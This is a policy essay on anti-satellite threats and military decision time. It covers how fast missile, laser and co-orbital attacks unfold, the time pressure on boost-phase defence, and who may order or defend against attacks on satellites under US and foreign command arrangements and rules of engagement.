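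Geostationary satellites are much safer from missiles. By a simple ballistic calculation, a missile fired straight up with barely enough speed to reach them would take about four hours. A Chinese launch in 2013 reached about 30,000 km and looked more like a weapon test than the scientific experiment China announced, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The foundation thinks China's high-orbit missiles are probably still experimental. No country has acknowledged having such a weapon, and there is no evidence of one in service, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

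Lasers and jammers give no warning between firing and effect. Light from a laser on the ground reaches a satellite at 500 km in less than two thousandths of a second. Wright and colleagues estimate that a laser as weak as a laser pointer, focused with a small mirror, could hide a patch 10 metres in radius from a satellite camera with one-metre resolution. Hiding a patch 10 km in radius would take about a kilowatt, and a beam that strong would also damage part of the camera's detector.

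Any protection against the first flash, such as a shutter that closes over the camera, therefore has to be automatic. A shutter uses no force against anyone. Retaliation can wait for a person to decide, because it won't undo the flash.

Only the defender faces this time pressure. A state that decides to jam, dazzle or destroy someone else's satellite can choose when to act and consult whomever it likes first. India's missile flew for less than three minutes, but people had chosen the target and prepared the launch long before. A weapon's speed therefore doesn't justify removing human approval from a planned attack.

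### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Space-based interceptors leave the least time to decide. Golden Dome's planners want many of them to strike missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are still firing and before the missiles can release warheads or decoys. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), and most of that time is not available for deciding.

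The physicists modelled North Korea's Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. Sensors would detect it 30 seconds after launch, and by 45 seconds the system would have tracked its course well enough to aim an interceptor. The interceptor would have to hit by 165 seconds, or 10 or 20 seconds sooner to protect northern American cities or Alaska. Even an interceptor fired at 45 seconds would have only 120 seconds to reach the missile, so the system would have to fire "almost automatically".

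The study also considers adding "decision time" after the first estimate of the missile's course, so that people or software could check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, a different missile or a spoof. Thirty seconds of decision time would cut the interceptor's flight from 120 seconds to 90, so each interceptor could cover a smaller area and the system would need more of them. The number in orbit needed to stop one Hwasong-18 would rise from 1,600 to 3,600. For the slower-burning, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, it would rise only from 400 to 500.

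The American Physical Society estimates that 400 interceptors would initially cost $8 billion to $13 billion, or about $20 million to $33 million each. At that price, the 2,000 extra interceptors for the Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheaper launches and mass production could reduce this a lot, perhaps by a factor of ten. Still, cost is the main obstacle to human approval here, since a government willing to pay for the extra interceptors could have the 30 seconds.

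Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, has since argued against a purely automatic system. In *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) writes that a defence would usually need 30 seconds or more to tell whether a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attacking course, and that limited decision time raises the risk of firing by mistake, for example at a rocket carrying a satellite. Lamb also notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after only 150 seconds of boost, which leaves even less time to decide.

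The number of interceptors needed depends heavily on the assumptions. For ten Hwasong-18 missiles launched together, the physicists calculate 16,000 interceptors with no decision time and 36,000 with 30 seconds. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about 7,800 for a ten-missile attack. No such system is operating yet, and the government has not published a design, so nobody outside the government can say how many seconds the system will allow for human judgement.

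### Where a person fits

The table applies these figures to each case. The last column is a judgement, and it assumes a working link and an alert crew.

| Situation | Time available | Most that a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own planned attack, with any weapon | As long as it likes | Approve each shot |
| Weapon climbing from low to geostationary orbit | 1.5 to 5 hours | Approve each shot |
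| Satellite 50 km away, closing at 10 m/s | 83 minutes | Approve each shot |
| Satellite 50 km away, closing at 100 m/s | 8 minutes | Approve each shot if the commander is on the line, otherwise only veto |
| Missile aimed at a low satellite | About 2 minutes after detection | Only veto an automatic response |
| Boost-phase defence with 30 seconds of decision time | 30 seconds | Only veto |
| Boost-phase defence without decision time | None | Decide beforehand |
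| Head-on pass in low orbit, first noticed at 1,000 km | 71 seconds | Decide beforehand |
| Projectile from a satellite 1 km away | 10 seconds | Decide beforehand |
| Incoming laser or jamming | None before the effect | Decide beforehand on automatic protection, approve any retaliation |

### When the link fails

The Space Review essay has a sound reply to much of this. If jamming or a cyberattack cuts the link, the signal delay stretches into "practical infinity". However slowly the attacker is moving, an operator with 83 minutes to decide can't control a satellite they can't reach. Jamming is already a danger, and Secure World Foundation reports that it has increased extensively in Iran.

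The same thing can happen without jamming. Suppose a guard satellite in low orbit relies on a single ground station, and an unknown satellite begins its 83-minute approach just as the guard satellite passes out of the station's view. When contact returns 80 minutes later, the unknown satellite is three minutes away.

If the link to its operators fails, a guard satellite that needs approval for each shot will hold its fire, and its owner may lose a satellite as a result. One that fires unless someone vetoes the shot will keep operating, and nobody will be able to stop it from firing.

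A slow attack leaves time for milder measures, such as having software move the threatened satellite away. Even at 1 metre per second, it would travel nearly 5 km during an 80-minute gap in contact. The approaching satellite might follow, but that would use up its fuel and give the operators much better evidence of its purpose once the link returned.

It is harder to decide whether the guard should also be able to fire while it is cut off from the ground, partly because links and satellites can fail for reasons other than an attack. In 1996 an Indonesian company jammed a communications satellite in a dispute over a crowded stretch of geostationary orbit, according to Wright and colleagues. In August 1993 the European satellite Olympus lost control and began to spin at the peak of a meteor shower. Dalal and colleagues report that investigators think a meteoroid probably hit it but never established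 the cause. A guard that is cut off would have only its own sensors to distinguish such cases from an attack.

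## Who may order an attack on a satellite?

In the United States, the authority to order an attack on a satellite long rested with the president or the defence secretary. The fullest public account of how this has changed is *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming*, which the defence news site Breaking Defense published in May 2025 after talking to more than a dozen current and former officials and outside experts. Some of them said that the commander of US Space Command may now order certain kinds of jamming and dazzling, but none described a similar change for destroying a satellite. The government keeps the actual grants of authority secret.

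### From the president to the crew

The American chain of command for operations runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who each direct operations in a region or in a field such as space. US Space Command is the combatant command for space. People often confuse it with the Space Force, the armed service that trains and equips the crews Space Command directs in operations. *DAFPD13-6* (2023), a Department of the Air Force policy directive, describes the department as a provider of space capabilities to the president, the defence secretary and the combatant commanders. Troy Meink, who announced the American weapons in orbit in September 2026, therefore runs the department that supplies such weapons but is not in the chain of command that orders their use.

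A 2018 provision of the US Code put the commander of an earlier version of Space Command under US Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces. In 2019 the government set up Space Command as a full combatant command, and its commander has since answered directly to the defence secretary rather than through the head of Strategic Command.

The Space Force's deltas, units roughly equivalent to an Air Force wing, sit below Space Command. A policy expert who works with the Space Force told Breaking Defense that pushing decisions down to delta commanders is a "founding principle" of the service. If that principle applied to weapons, a colonel commanding a delta could order an attack.

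Authority is less clear for spy satellites, because they belong to an intelligence agency, the National Reconnaissance Office. In 2019 Joseph Maguire, then acting director of national intelligence, announced that the agency would take direction from Space Command's commander "should conflict extend to space", Breaking Defense reported. The agency would then carry out defensive operations from a playbook that the two organisations had developed together. Maguire's statement didn't specify who decides that a conflict has reached space.

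The weapon may also belong to another military service. A Navy ship, for example, has destroyed a satellite. The Mitchell Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes air and space power, calls for options to attack enemy space systems from land, sea, air and cyberspace as well as from orbit, with every service supporting Space Command.

### The order to shoot down USA-193

In February 2008 the American reconnaissance satellite USA-193 was about to fall to Earth out of control, carrying about 450 kg of hydrazine, a toxic fuel. President George W. Bush decided that the military should try to destroy it first, and left final approval to his defence secretary, Robert Gates.

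According to the Pentagon, Gates gave permission to fire in the early afternoon of 20 February, Washington time. He was travelling, and had consulted General James Cartwright, the second most senior American officer, and General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command. The cruiser USS Lake Erie fired its missile more than eight hours later, at about 10:26 that night. The permission covered one target on one occasion.

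The case is a poor guide to wartime practice because the satellite was American and undefended, and the government had weeks to prepare. The shot was also bound to look like a weapon test to other countries, which was reason enough to involve the president. But the case does show that approval at the top need not delay the shot, since Gates had already agreed by the time the satellite came within range.

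### Why presidents kept the decision

The main reason was that some satellites warn of missile launches and others carry orders to nuclear forces. A government that suddenly lost them might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. American officials therefore thought that destroying such a satellite deserved the same consideration as launching a nuclear weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

The US president has controlled decisions to attack satellites since at least the Clinton administration. The restrictions were first aimed mainly at destructive missiles, because the United States had by then tested only two ways of destroying a satellite, a nuclear explosion in space and a missile launched from an F-15 fighter. Later administrations extended them to other kinds of interference. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in President Trump's first term, would not discuss the secret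 policy, but told Breaking Defense that presidents keep control of some weapons, such as nuclear ones, and may leave others to lower commanders.

The nuclear argument for requiring the president's approval depends on what the target satellite does, but the restriction applied to the weapon. This mismatch matters more now than it did when few satellites were plausible targets. An enemy might use a commercial imaging satellite to find American ships, and destroying that satellite would not blind anyone's nuclear forces. It could still scatter debris and widen a war, which are also reasons to ask the president, but they are weaker reasons when the attack is ten minutes of jamming.

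Attitudes in Washington shifted after China's 2013 launch towards geostationary orbit, where many important American military satellites operate. Breaking Defense calls the launch a pivotal moment. American leaders had already worried that attacking a satellite could start a conflict, and they began to worry that they would also be too slow to protect their own satellites.

### "If directed", "if necessary", "when directed"

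Published US policy gives some indication of who decides. The White House's 1996 space policy committed the country to protecting its freedom of action in space and, "if directed", denying such freedom to adversaries. A senior military official of the time told Breaking Defense that these two words were a key reflection of the president's control over anti-satellite decisions. A 1999 Department of Defense directive was more explicit, allowing force in response to interference with American satellites "if directed by the National Command Authorities", then the Pentagon's term for the president and the defence secretary.

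The Bush administration's *U.S. National Space Policy* (2006) kept "if directed". In 2010 the Obama administration replaced it with "if necessary", which the Trump administration also used in 2020, according to Breaking Defense. That year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, changed "if directed" to "when directed" in their doctrine for space operations. One expert suggested to Breaking Defense that "when" reflected how military leaders increasingly believed a future war would inevitably reach space.

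The texts give only weak support for reading this as a steady loosening. The 1996 policy also lists "countering, if necessary," hostile space systems among the tasks of national defence, so "if necessary" was there from the start. The 2006 policy has both phrases too, with "if necessary" in its general principles and "if directed" in its list of tasks for the defence secretary. "If necessary" sets a condition for acting, while "if directed" requires an order. A government can drop "if directed" from its public policy and keep the requirement for an order in a secret one.

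Officials didn't always treat the wording as precise, either. Robert Bell, a Clinton White House official, used the phrase "if required" when he described the 1996 policy to an Air Force Association convention in September 1998, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bell at the White House*. The same article stated that the military had no charter for offensive operations in defence of space, which Bell disputed. Since people inside and outside the government disagreed about the policy two years after its publication, little can be inferred from a one-word change in a later policy.

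"When directed" still requires someone to give a direction. The White House's 2020 *National Space Policy* promises a response to attacks on American satellites at a time and place "of our choosing", but "our" could mean the president or a general. Breaking Defense could not establish why the wording changed. The published policies show only that they openly mentioned the need for an order before 2010 and mostly didn't afterwards.

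### What officials told Breaking Defense

The interviews are better evidence, though they have problems too. A former senior Space Force official said that the government had "delegated some authorities down to Space Command commander under certain circumstances", but that this was not enough. A handful of sources said that approval requirements had gradually loosened over the previous decade for some temporary or reversible actions, such as jamming or the use of lasers. Commanders used to need a decision from above in each case, but apparently no longer do for some of these actions. The former Space Force official said the changes sped up after the government set up Space Command in 2019.

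The sources gave no sign that anyone had relaxed the requirement for the president or the defence secretary to approve the destruction of a satellite. A former senior Pentagon official said that before 2020 nobody had ever delegated the power to destroy another country's satellite by kinetic means. That statement does not cover the years since. The official may have chosen 2020 because they stopped seeing the secret documents then, or because something changed. The official also warned against generalising, because there are "too many combinations of possible effects and possible causes".

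Three sources said the Biden administration was still arguing about further delegation in the summer of 2024. Another former Pentagon official described an effort by the defence secretary's space policy office to move authority over offensive counterspace weapons from the White House to the secretary, and eventually to the head of Space Command. This suggests that the White House still held at least some of that authority in 2024. Breaking Defense did not report how the argument ended.

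Most of the sources were anonymous, and several came from organisations that want more authority. A former Space Force official has an incentive to describe the remaining restrictions as tight, and the Space Force was making the same case in public. Its *Space Warfighting Framework* of April 2025 cautioned commanders that overly restrictive rules might make service members "hesitate to act". But the sources agreed on the general direction, and people campaigning for more delegation would have little reason to claim falsely that some had already happened. Some authority has therefore probably been delegated. The claim that this excludes authority to destroy satellites is weaker, because it rests on sources not mentioning something they might have had to keep secret.

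Some attacks are neither reversible nor kinetic, so they fall outside both categories. A laser can burn out a satellite's camera without breaking the satellite apart, and a cyberattack can permanently disable a satellite without touching it. It is unclear from the published account who may order these attacks.

### Approving a war plan approves what is in it

John Plumb, who headed the Pentagon's space policy office under President Biden, told Breaking Defense that the administration had let military planners include space warfare in their ordinary plans and wargames. Before that, small groups with special clearances planned for it separately, because the government keeps most details of its counterspace weapons secret even from its own planners.

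This change affects who decides. Under the procedure Plumb described, planners write an operational plan that includes specific effects in space, such as cutting off a certain kind of enemy satellite communication, and the defence secretary approves it. If a war begins, the order to carry out the plan also approves the effects in it, and the head of Space Command "can order those effects as he/she sees fit".

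Suppose a plan for a war in the western Pacific includes jamming enemy reconnaissance satellites during the first week. The defence secretary signs it in peacetime. Three years later, a new president orders the plan into effect after an attack on American ships. Under Plumb's procedure, Space Command's commander would need no further permission to jam the satellites, and could choose the day and perhaps the particular satellite. The new president might not have thought about the jamming unless briefed on it. A president who wanted to fight at sea but leave satellites alone would have to notice that part of the plan and remove it.

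The procedure therefore keeps the president in charge, but once a plan is approved, the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, even if the president has given space no particular thought. Under case-by-case approval, someone would have to ask the president first.

In the terms used here, this is advance authorisation combined with delegation, which is how armed forces handle most other weapons. Breaking Defense notes that the president has to approve major combat operations and the general rules of engagement, and that the combatant commander then usually chooses the weapon and target and can delegate that choice further. Plumb said the aim was to "normalize space as a military operational domain". He would not say whether the plans may include destroying satellites, which is the most important thing to know about them.

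War plans are also not in effect in peacetime, so if an unknown satellite approaches an American one then, the commander has to rely on delegated authority or on the rules for self-defence.

### Has anything changed since?

Several recent documents give Space Command or the Space Force the job of attacking satellites, but they do not grant the authority to order an attack. A command can have that job and train for it regularly, yet still need the president's permission to attack a single satellite. Breaking Defense's *New DoD space policy directive clarifies Space Force, Space Command roles* (2024) reported that a revised Pentagon directive made Space Command responsible for "offensive" as well as "defensive" operations. The 2022 version had left out "offensive". An update of the joint doctrine also has Space Command conducting both kinds of operation in a conflict, against satellites, their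 ground stations and the links between them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Updated Joint Doctrine Establishes SPACECOM’s Offensive, Defensive Space Operations*.

*Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Trump, 2025), the executive order of 18 December 2025, emphasises the Space Force's role in attack as well as defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Order Underlines Space Force’s Counterspace Mission*. The Space Force supplies the crews and weapons but does not command them in war, so emphasising its attack mission would not by itself give any commander the power to order an attack.

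Meink's announcement in September 2026 concerned the existence of weapons in orbit, and he didn't mention who may order their use. Putting a weapon in orbit and using it are separate decisions, and the Air Force has treated them that way before. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, planners at Air Force Space Command in the Bush years held that national policy already allowed them to deploy anti-satellite weapons as needed, and that they needed approval from the president or defence secretary only to use force.

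Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* again suggested in October 2026 that the weapons are jammers or spoofers. If so, their effects are reversible, and Breaking Defense's sources described some delegation of authority for effects of that kind. Space Command's commander might therefore be able to order their use without asking for permission. That inference depends on the weapons being jammers or spoofers, and on Breaking Defense's reporting from 16 months before the announcement.

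The table separates what officials have said publicly from what anonymous sources told reporters.

| American action | Who may order it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming or dazzling | Space Command's commander in some circumstances, otherwise someone higher | Anonymous officials, 2025 |
| Destroying a satellite kinetically | President or defence secretary | Anonymous officials, 2025; consistent with the 2008 case |
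| Permanent damage without a collision or explosion | Unclear | None |
| Effects in an approved war plan, once the order comes to carry it out | Space Command's commander | Plumb, on the record; he would not say whether destruction can be included |
| Defensive operations by spy satellites during a conflict in space | Space Command's commander, using a shared playbook | Maguire, on the record, 2019 |

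### Delegating by reversibility

Clayton Swope has proposed making the split between reversible and irreversible actions a general rule. In CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* (June 2025), Swope imagines a tactical commander facing a threat from a hostile satellite, who could jam the signal that controls it or destroy it with a missile. Either might remove the threat, but the missile carries a higher risk of escalation. Swope would therefore delegate reversible actions to tactical commanders "at the lowest possible level" and keep irreversible ones higher up, possibly with the joint force commander.

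For space, the joint force commander is the head of Space Command. Breaking Defense's sources say that only the president or the defence secretary can now approve the destruction of a satellite. If they are right, Swope's "higher level" could be lower than the level required now. The proposal might therefore loosen the rules for both kinds of action, even though it looks like a compromise between delegation and central control.

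The arguments for delegating this authority to tactical commanders are mostly about time and practice. A tactical commander on shift can answer in seconds, whereas a president may be asleep or in the air. Swope argues that keeping the authority with senior leaders has also made it difficult to include counterspace weapons in the rules of engagement at all, so commanders get little experience with them. Swope wants training to accompany the delegation because so few officers know these weapons, but it would be safer for the training to come first.

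The biggest problem is that even a brief, reversible attack can be dangerous if the target warns of missiles. Early-warning satellites detect a missile by the heat of its engines, so five minutes of jamming could hide a launch completely if no other satellite was watching. The satellite's owner, not knowing that the jamming would stop, might spend those five minutes preparing for a nuclear attack. Swope recognises that attacks on missile-warning systems invite misinterpretation, but the proposed division doesn't account for the target.

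One fix is for a senior commander to delegate authority by target as well as by effect, allowing jamming in general but forbidding it against a list of satellites with nuclear roles. That would work for satellites built only for missile warning. It would work less well for communications satellites, because one satellite can carry both nuclear orders and routine military messages, and the Americans may not know which foreign satellites carry both.

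The effects of jamming also vary in reach. Jamming a downlink affects receivers within range of the jammer, perhaps a single enemy unit. Jamming an uplink can cut off everyone who uses the same channel, including people on another continent. Swope points out that a commander in the Middle East who disables a system that relies on space may end up acting in another commander's region. A low-level commander could reasonably have authority to jam downlinks locally but need permission to jam an uplink.

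Lasers don't fit the rule neatly, since a commander with permission to dazzle a satellite could easily do permanent harm. The permission would need to set a maximum power for each kind of target, which requires knowing how much light the target's camera can take. Jammers are a better place to start delegating. The former senior Space Force official who spoke to Breaking Defense also saw "lots of room" to delegate the use of weapons with reversible effects without destabilising results.

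None of this requires delegating the decision to lower-level commanders. The defence secretary has stayed involved even in peacetime conduct. In February 2023 Lloyd Austin personally approved eight rules of responsible behaviour in space proposed by Space Command's commander, according to U.S. Space Command's *Publications*. If the concern is speed, the government could also put a senior decision-maker on call, as it does for nuclear warning. This would require staff and attention, and it would fail if the communication links failed, but it would avoid giving a colonel a decision that might start a war.

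### Other countries

India's anti-satellite test of March 2019 is the clearest foreign case, because an official described the decision. G. Satheesh Reddy, then head of the defence research agency that built the missile, said the national security adviser, Ajit Doval, gave the go-ahead with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's agreement. The order went from the prime minister's office to a research agency. India was still setting up its joint military space agency at the time, so the test is weak evidence of who would order an attack in a war.

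In the other main space powers, constitutional law or convention determines who heads the chain of command. The French president is head of the armed forces, and the chief of the defence staff commands operations under the president's authority. In Britain the prime minister and cabinet decide on the use of force, and ministers approve rules of engagement. France set up a space command in 2019 and Britain in 2021. The Russian president is supreme commander-in-chief, and Russia's Space Forces are a branch of its Aerospace Forces. In China the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and since a reorganisation in 2024 the military space force has reported to it directly.

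These arrangements don't settle who may order an attack in practice. The US Constitution, for example, makes the president commander-in-chief but doesn't specify who may switch on a jammer. Russian forces jam satellite navigation signals so routinely that Moscow seems unlikely to approve each case, which suggests that somebody lower down has standing permission. That is a guess based on their behaviour, and it doesn't show who could order the destruction of a satellite.

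China's 2007 anti-satellite test shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who authorised the destruction of a satellite. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites on 11 January, but its foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it, perhaps because the generals had not told the diplomats or because the leadership preferred to keep quiet. Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, publicly questioned how high in the Chinese government the approval had gone. It is hard to believe that Hu Jintao, who then chaired the Central Military Commission, knew nothing about the programme, but he could have approved it without knowing the date of the test.

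## When may a commander defend a satellite without asking for permission?

An American commander whose forces come under attack may fight back without asking permission. This right extends to defending satellites. The general test is public and requires that someone has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Most of the text on who may apply that test in orbit is secret. The public part settles a few cases, but the danger from a satellite often depends on what its owner intends to do with it, which can't be seen through a telescope.

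### Standing and supplemental rules

The current American standing ROE, which apply in peace and war, date from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. The general rules in the copy are almost complete, but the chapter on space has large gaps. In 2025 several sources told Breaking Defense that the 2005 rules were still largely in force, with some revisions.

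Supplemental ROE adapt the standing rules to a particular mission. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US Army lawyers, measures reserved to the president, the defence secretary or a combatant commander generally permit something, such as the use of a weapon that is otherwise off limits, while measures open to lower commanders only restrict. A commander may use any lawful weapon that nobody has reserved or restricted. This default has had little effect on anti-satellite weapons, because presidents and defence secretaries long reserved the decision to use them.

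The 2005 rules set aside a hundred numbered entries for supplemental measures on space, but all of them were blank ("Reserved for future use"). Planners may have filled them in since, but the public would not know, because the list becomes secret once any measure is added.

Supplemental rules can't remove a unit's right to defend itself, so whether a commander needs permission depends largely on whether the action counts as self-defence or as part of a mission. A commander who jams a satellite to stop it from ramming an American one is acting in self-defence. If the commander jams it so that a fleet can sail unseen, the jamming is part of a mission and the commander needs authority to use the weapon. Army lawyers acknowledge in *Rules of Engagement* that the line between the two is not always clear.

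### The test for self-defence

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated, including force that directly impedes the work of American forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of this kind. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and officers at any level may judge whether force is imminent, using everything they know at the time.

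The response must be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that a commander may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues. Under the American rules, a proportionate response can be stronger than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope don't exceed what is needed to respond decisively. If there is time, the commander should also warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

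The space chapter adds conditions that commanders must follow as far as practicable. They should prefer local, temporary, reversible effects, minimise debris and avoid anything that could escalate hostilities. They should also avoid interfering with other countries' missile-warning satellites and with the satellites used to verify arms-control treaties. Breaking Defense's sources said the instruction on debris still applies. "Minimise" is weaker than a ban, so it leaves room for breaking up an attacking satellite if nothing else would work, but the reported need for approval by the president or the defence secretary would probably still apply.

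Any commander who controls a satellite is explicitly allowed to move it, turn it or switch it off. This permission would be unnecessary if the commander could shoot just as freely, which suggests that the secret paragraphs reserve at least some weapons for higher commanders.

### A missile on its way up

The clearest case for acting without permission is a missile climbing towards an American satellite. Clayton Swope of CSIS says this would certainly be an imminent risk, though perhaps not to human life, and thinks a commander of space forces could reasonably rely on the standing rules of engagement to stop it. For the first minute or so, however, the missile's target may be uncertain. China in 2007 and India in 2019 fired missiles at their own satellites, and rockets carrying ordinary satellites climb through the same altitudes.

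Once the target is clear, the commander has about two minutes to find an effective response. Moving the satellite needs no permission but may not evade a homing weapon. Jamming the weapon's guidance would fit the preference for temporary effects, but it works only if the weapon relies on radar or a radio link.

Bombing the launcher after the missile has left can't save the satellite, so the strike passes the necessity test only if the launch crew is preparing another missile. According to *Space Warfighting* (2025), a US Space Force framework for planners, an attack on an enemy's anti-satellite weapon may count as either offensive or defensive, but a commander can justify only a defensive attack under the standing rules.

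### A satellite that arrives unannounced

In the earlier example, an unknown satellite appears 50 km from the guard satellite, closing at 10 metres per second, with no notice from its owner. Flying close to another satellite is not in itself a use of force. The US Space Force lists defence, attack, intelligence, maintenance, training and research among the possible purposes of such an approach. If a close approach alone showed hostile intent, China could shoot at the American inspection satellites that have approached its own.

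The commander therefore needs further evidence, such as intelligence that craft of this type carry a weapon, a course that keeps correcting towards the guard after the guard has dodged, or a political crisis. Since "imminent" does not mean "immediate", the commander may act before the last moment, but the public rules don't specify how long before.

The 83 minutes also leave time for a warning. Ships can call each other on a shared radio channel, and the 2005 rules name the channel to use in disputes over wreckage. Satellites have no equivalent, so the warning would have to go to the owner on the ground, if the owner is known.

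If the unknown satellite keeps approaching, jamming its control link could easily backfire, even though it seems a mild way to stop it. If a faulty thruster has put the satellite on a collision course, its controllers need that link to correct the problem. If it is flying itself, jamming may change nothing. Moving the guard satellite away first is better, since a broken satellite won't follow it.

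### Jamming of GPS

GPS jamming usually affects only the receivers. The 2005 rules exclude widely distributed equipment such as GPS receivers from their definition of a "space asset". The commander of a jammed ship or aircraft would therefore start from the ordinary rules for operations at sea or in the air, even though the GPS signal comes from satellites.

Swope calls it debatable whether GPS jamming poses an imminent risk to human life. But under the American definition, force that directly impedes a mission is a hostile act even if it doesn't put lives at risk. The question is then whether jamming counts as force, which the released rules don't settle. They do require the defence secretary's approval before American forces conduct offensive information operations that would affect foreign navigation devices in peacetime, so the Pentagon evidently took such interference by its own forces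 seriously.

Necessity is easier to judge. A pilot who can navigate by other means has a weak case for bombing the jamming transmitter, especially because the bomb would probably kill its crew. If the jamming covers an incoming missile strike, it is part of an attack, and the case is much stronger.

### A camera that helps to aim missiles

Suppose an unarmed foreign imaging satellite passes over an American fleet, and a missile battery on the coast uses its pictures to find the ships. According to Swope, it is less clear here than in the missile case that a commander on land, at sea or in the air could call the satellite an imminent threat.

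Photographing military forces from orbit is not a hostile act, even if an adversary's missiles may miss without the pictures. Many countries, including the United States, photograph each other's forces from orbit in peacetime, and a rule that made this hostile would turn every reconnaissance satellite into a target. The Space Force describes protecting troops from attacks that rely on satellites as one of its two core duties, and *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* (Bingen, 2026) calls for credible military options to counter an adversary's use of space. These are good reasons to own weapons that can attack satellites and to use them in a war.

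If the battery is about to fire using targeting data from the satellite's next pass, dazzling the satellite's camera for the few minutes it is overhead could meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. Destroying the satellite would be much harder to justify. If the battery shows no sign of firing, hiding the fleet is a mission rather than self-defence, and the commander needs permission.

A unit's right of self-defence also covers other American forces "in the vicinity". A laser crew on another continent may not be close enough to a fleet in the Pacific to defend it under this right, and the fleet's commander may not control a laser.

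The decision is easier in war, because once an authorised official declares a force hostile, American units may attack it without waiting for it to act. Sources told Breaking Defense that military leaders also want looser rules for the run-up to a conflict and for attacking satellites that help an enemy target American forces. Commercial satellites would still be a problem in wartime. The space chapter directs commanders to avoid harmful interference with the satellites of non-hostile parties, and it is unclear whether a company that sells pictures to the enemy counts as non-hostile.

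### Risking lives for a satellite with no crew

Defending a satellite may mean killing people on the ground, such as the crew of a missile launcher or the staff of a control station. Swope notes that a missile or cyberattack against a ground station could be an effective way to stop a hostile satellite. He asks, but does not answer, whether killing people to protect a satellite would be proportionate.

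The 2005 rules seem to allow a commander to defend a satellite without asking for permission in some circumstances. Their proportionality test compares the response with what is needed to stop the attack, without weighing lives against equipment. They also allow force to protect property with nobody aboard. For example, if foreign forces use force to disrupt the recovery of vital American equipment from the sea, such as a lost nuclear weapon, American forces may respond proportionately.

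International law may be stricter. An article in Just Security argues that it limits self-defence with anti-satellite weapons more than a recent legal manual makes clear. *Humanity on the final frontier* (Kuplic and Sawmiller, 2024), written in a personal capacity by two lawyers then at US Space Command, describes a lack of clear standards for deciding when the law of armed conflict governs a particular military activity in space.

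Lives can depend on a satellite even if it has no crew. Losing a missile-warning satellite could endanger a city, while the loss of a spare weather satellite would mostly cost money. It therefore makes more sense to ask who depends on the satellite, and whether a milder response would work, than whether anyone is on board. For example, bombing a control station is hard to call necessary if jamming it would stop the attack.

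### The Space Force's warning about strict rules

The Space Force wants units to act on a commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders, especially when an enemy is disrupting communications. A short passage in the framework, which it released on 17 April 2025, warns that overly restrictive rules get people used to asking for approval, and that the resulting hesitation puts the mission and other American forces at risk, particularly against an opponent of similar strength. The passage also tells commanders to take legal advice and to weigh restrictions against risk and the need to succeed.

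Lieutenant General Shawn Bratton, then in charge of the Space Force's strategy and plans, presented the framework as part of the service's natural development (Albon (2025), *New Space Force ‘warfighting framework’ sharpens weaponization plans*). He also said that rules of engagement and positive identification, meaning certainty about what one is shooting at, are standard on land, at sea and in the air: "There's nothing different here" (Defense One (2025)). That is a fair description of the general rules, but positive identification differs in space, because a fighter pilot can often fly alongside an unknown aircraft and look at it.

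The 2005 rules, which predate the Space Force, already called for careful drafting and training to avoid "any hesitation" over whether and how to use force. Supplemental rules can't take away a unit's right of self-defence, so strict ones mainly affect missions.

One argument for restraint is that the other side may respond in self-defence. According to *Rules of Engagement*, one purpose of ROE is to keep American actions from forcing a potential opponent to do so. If a commander dazzles a harmless inspection satellite, its owner could plausibly treat that as a hostile act and respond. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* argued that ROE also convey national strategy to people who can see only their own part of a conflict. It was published after Hegseth told generals and admirals in September 2025 that American forces don't fight with "stupid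 rules of engagement". Hegseth used similar words in March 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responded that ROE must always accord with the laws of war, so a defence secretary can loosen them only within that limit.

The Space Force's argument is strongest when a commander has a few minutes to respond, as with a missile or a fast approach. If the commander has an hour or more, a little hesitation does almost no harm and may prevent a bad mistake. If there are only ten seconds to respond, looser rules for people make no difference because no person will be making the decision.

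### Why software struggles to judge intent

Four spacecraft could approach the guard satellite at the same speed for different reasons. One is there to photograph it, another is a servicing craft going to refuel a neighbouring satellite, a third has a stuck thruster, and the fourth will fire a projectile from a kilometre away. Their tracks could look alike for most of the approach, and the attacker has a strong reason to keep its track looking like the others.

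The 2005 chapter on aircraft lists possibilities for commanders to consider before they fire: the crew may be lost or in distress, hijackers may have taken control, or the craft may be derelict. Much the same doubts arise in orbit, where an owner may have lost contact with a satellite, a hacker may have taken it over, or it may be dead and drifting. With aircraft, commanders usually send a pilot to look, taking care not to startle anyone. Sending a satellite to look requires a close approach, which the unknown satellite's owner may find just as alarming.

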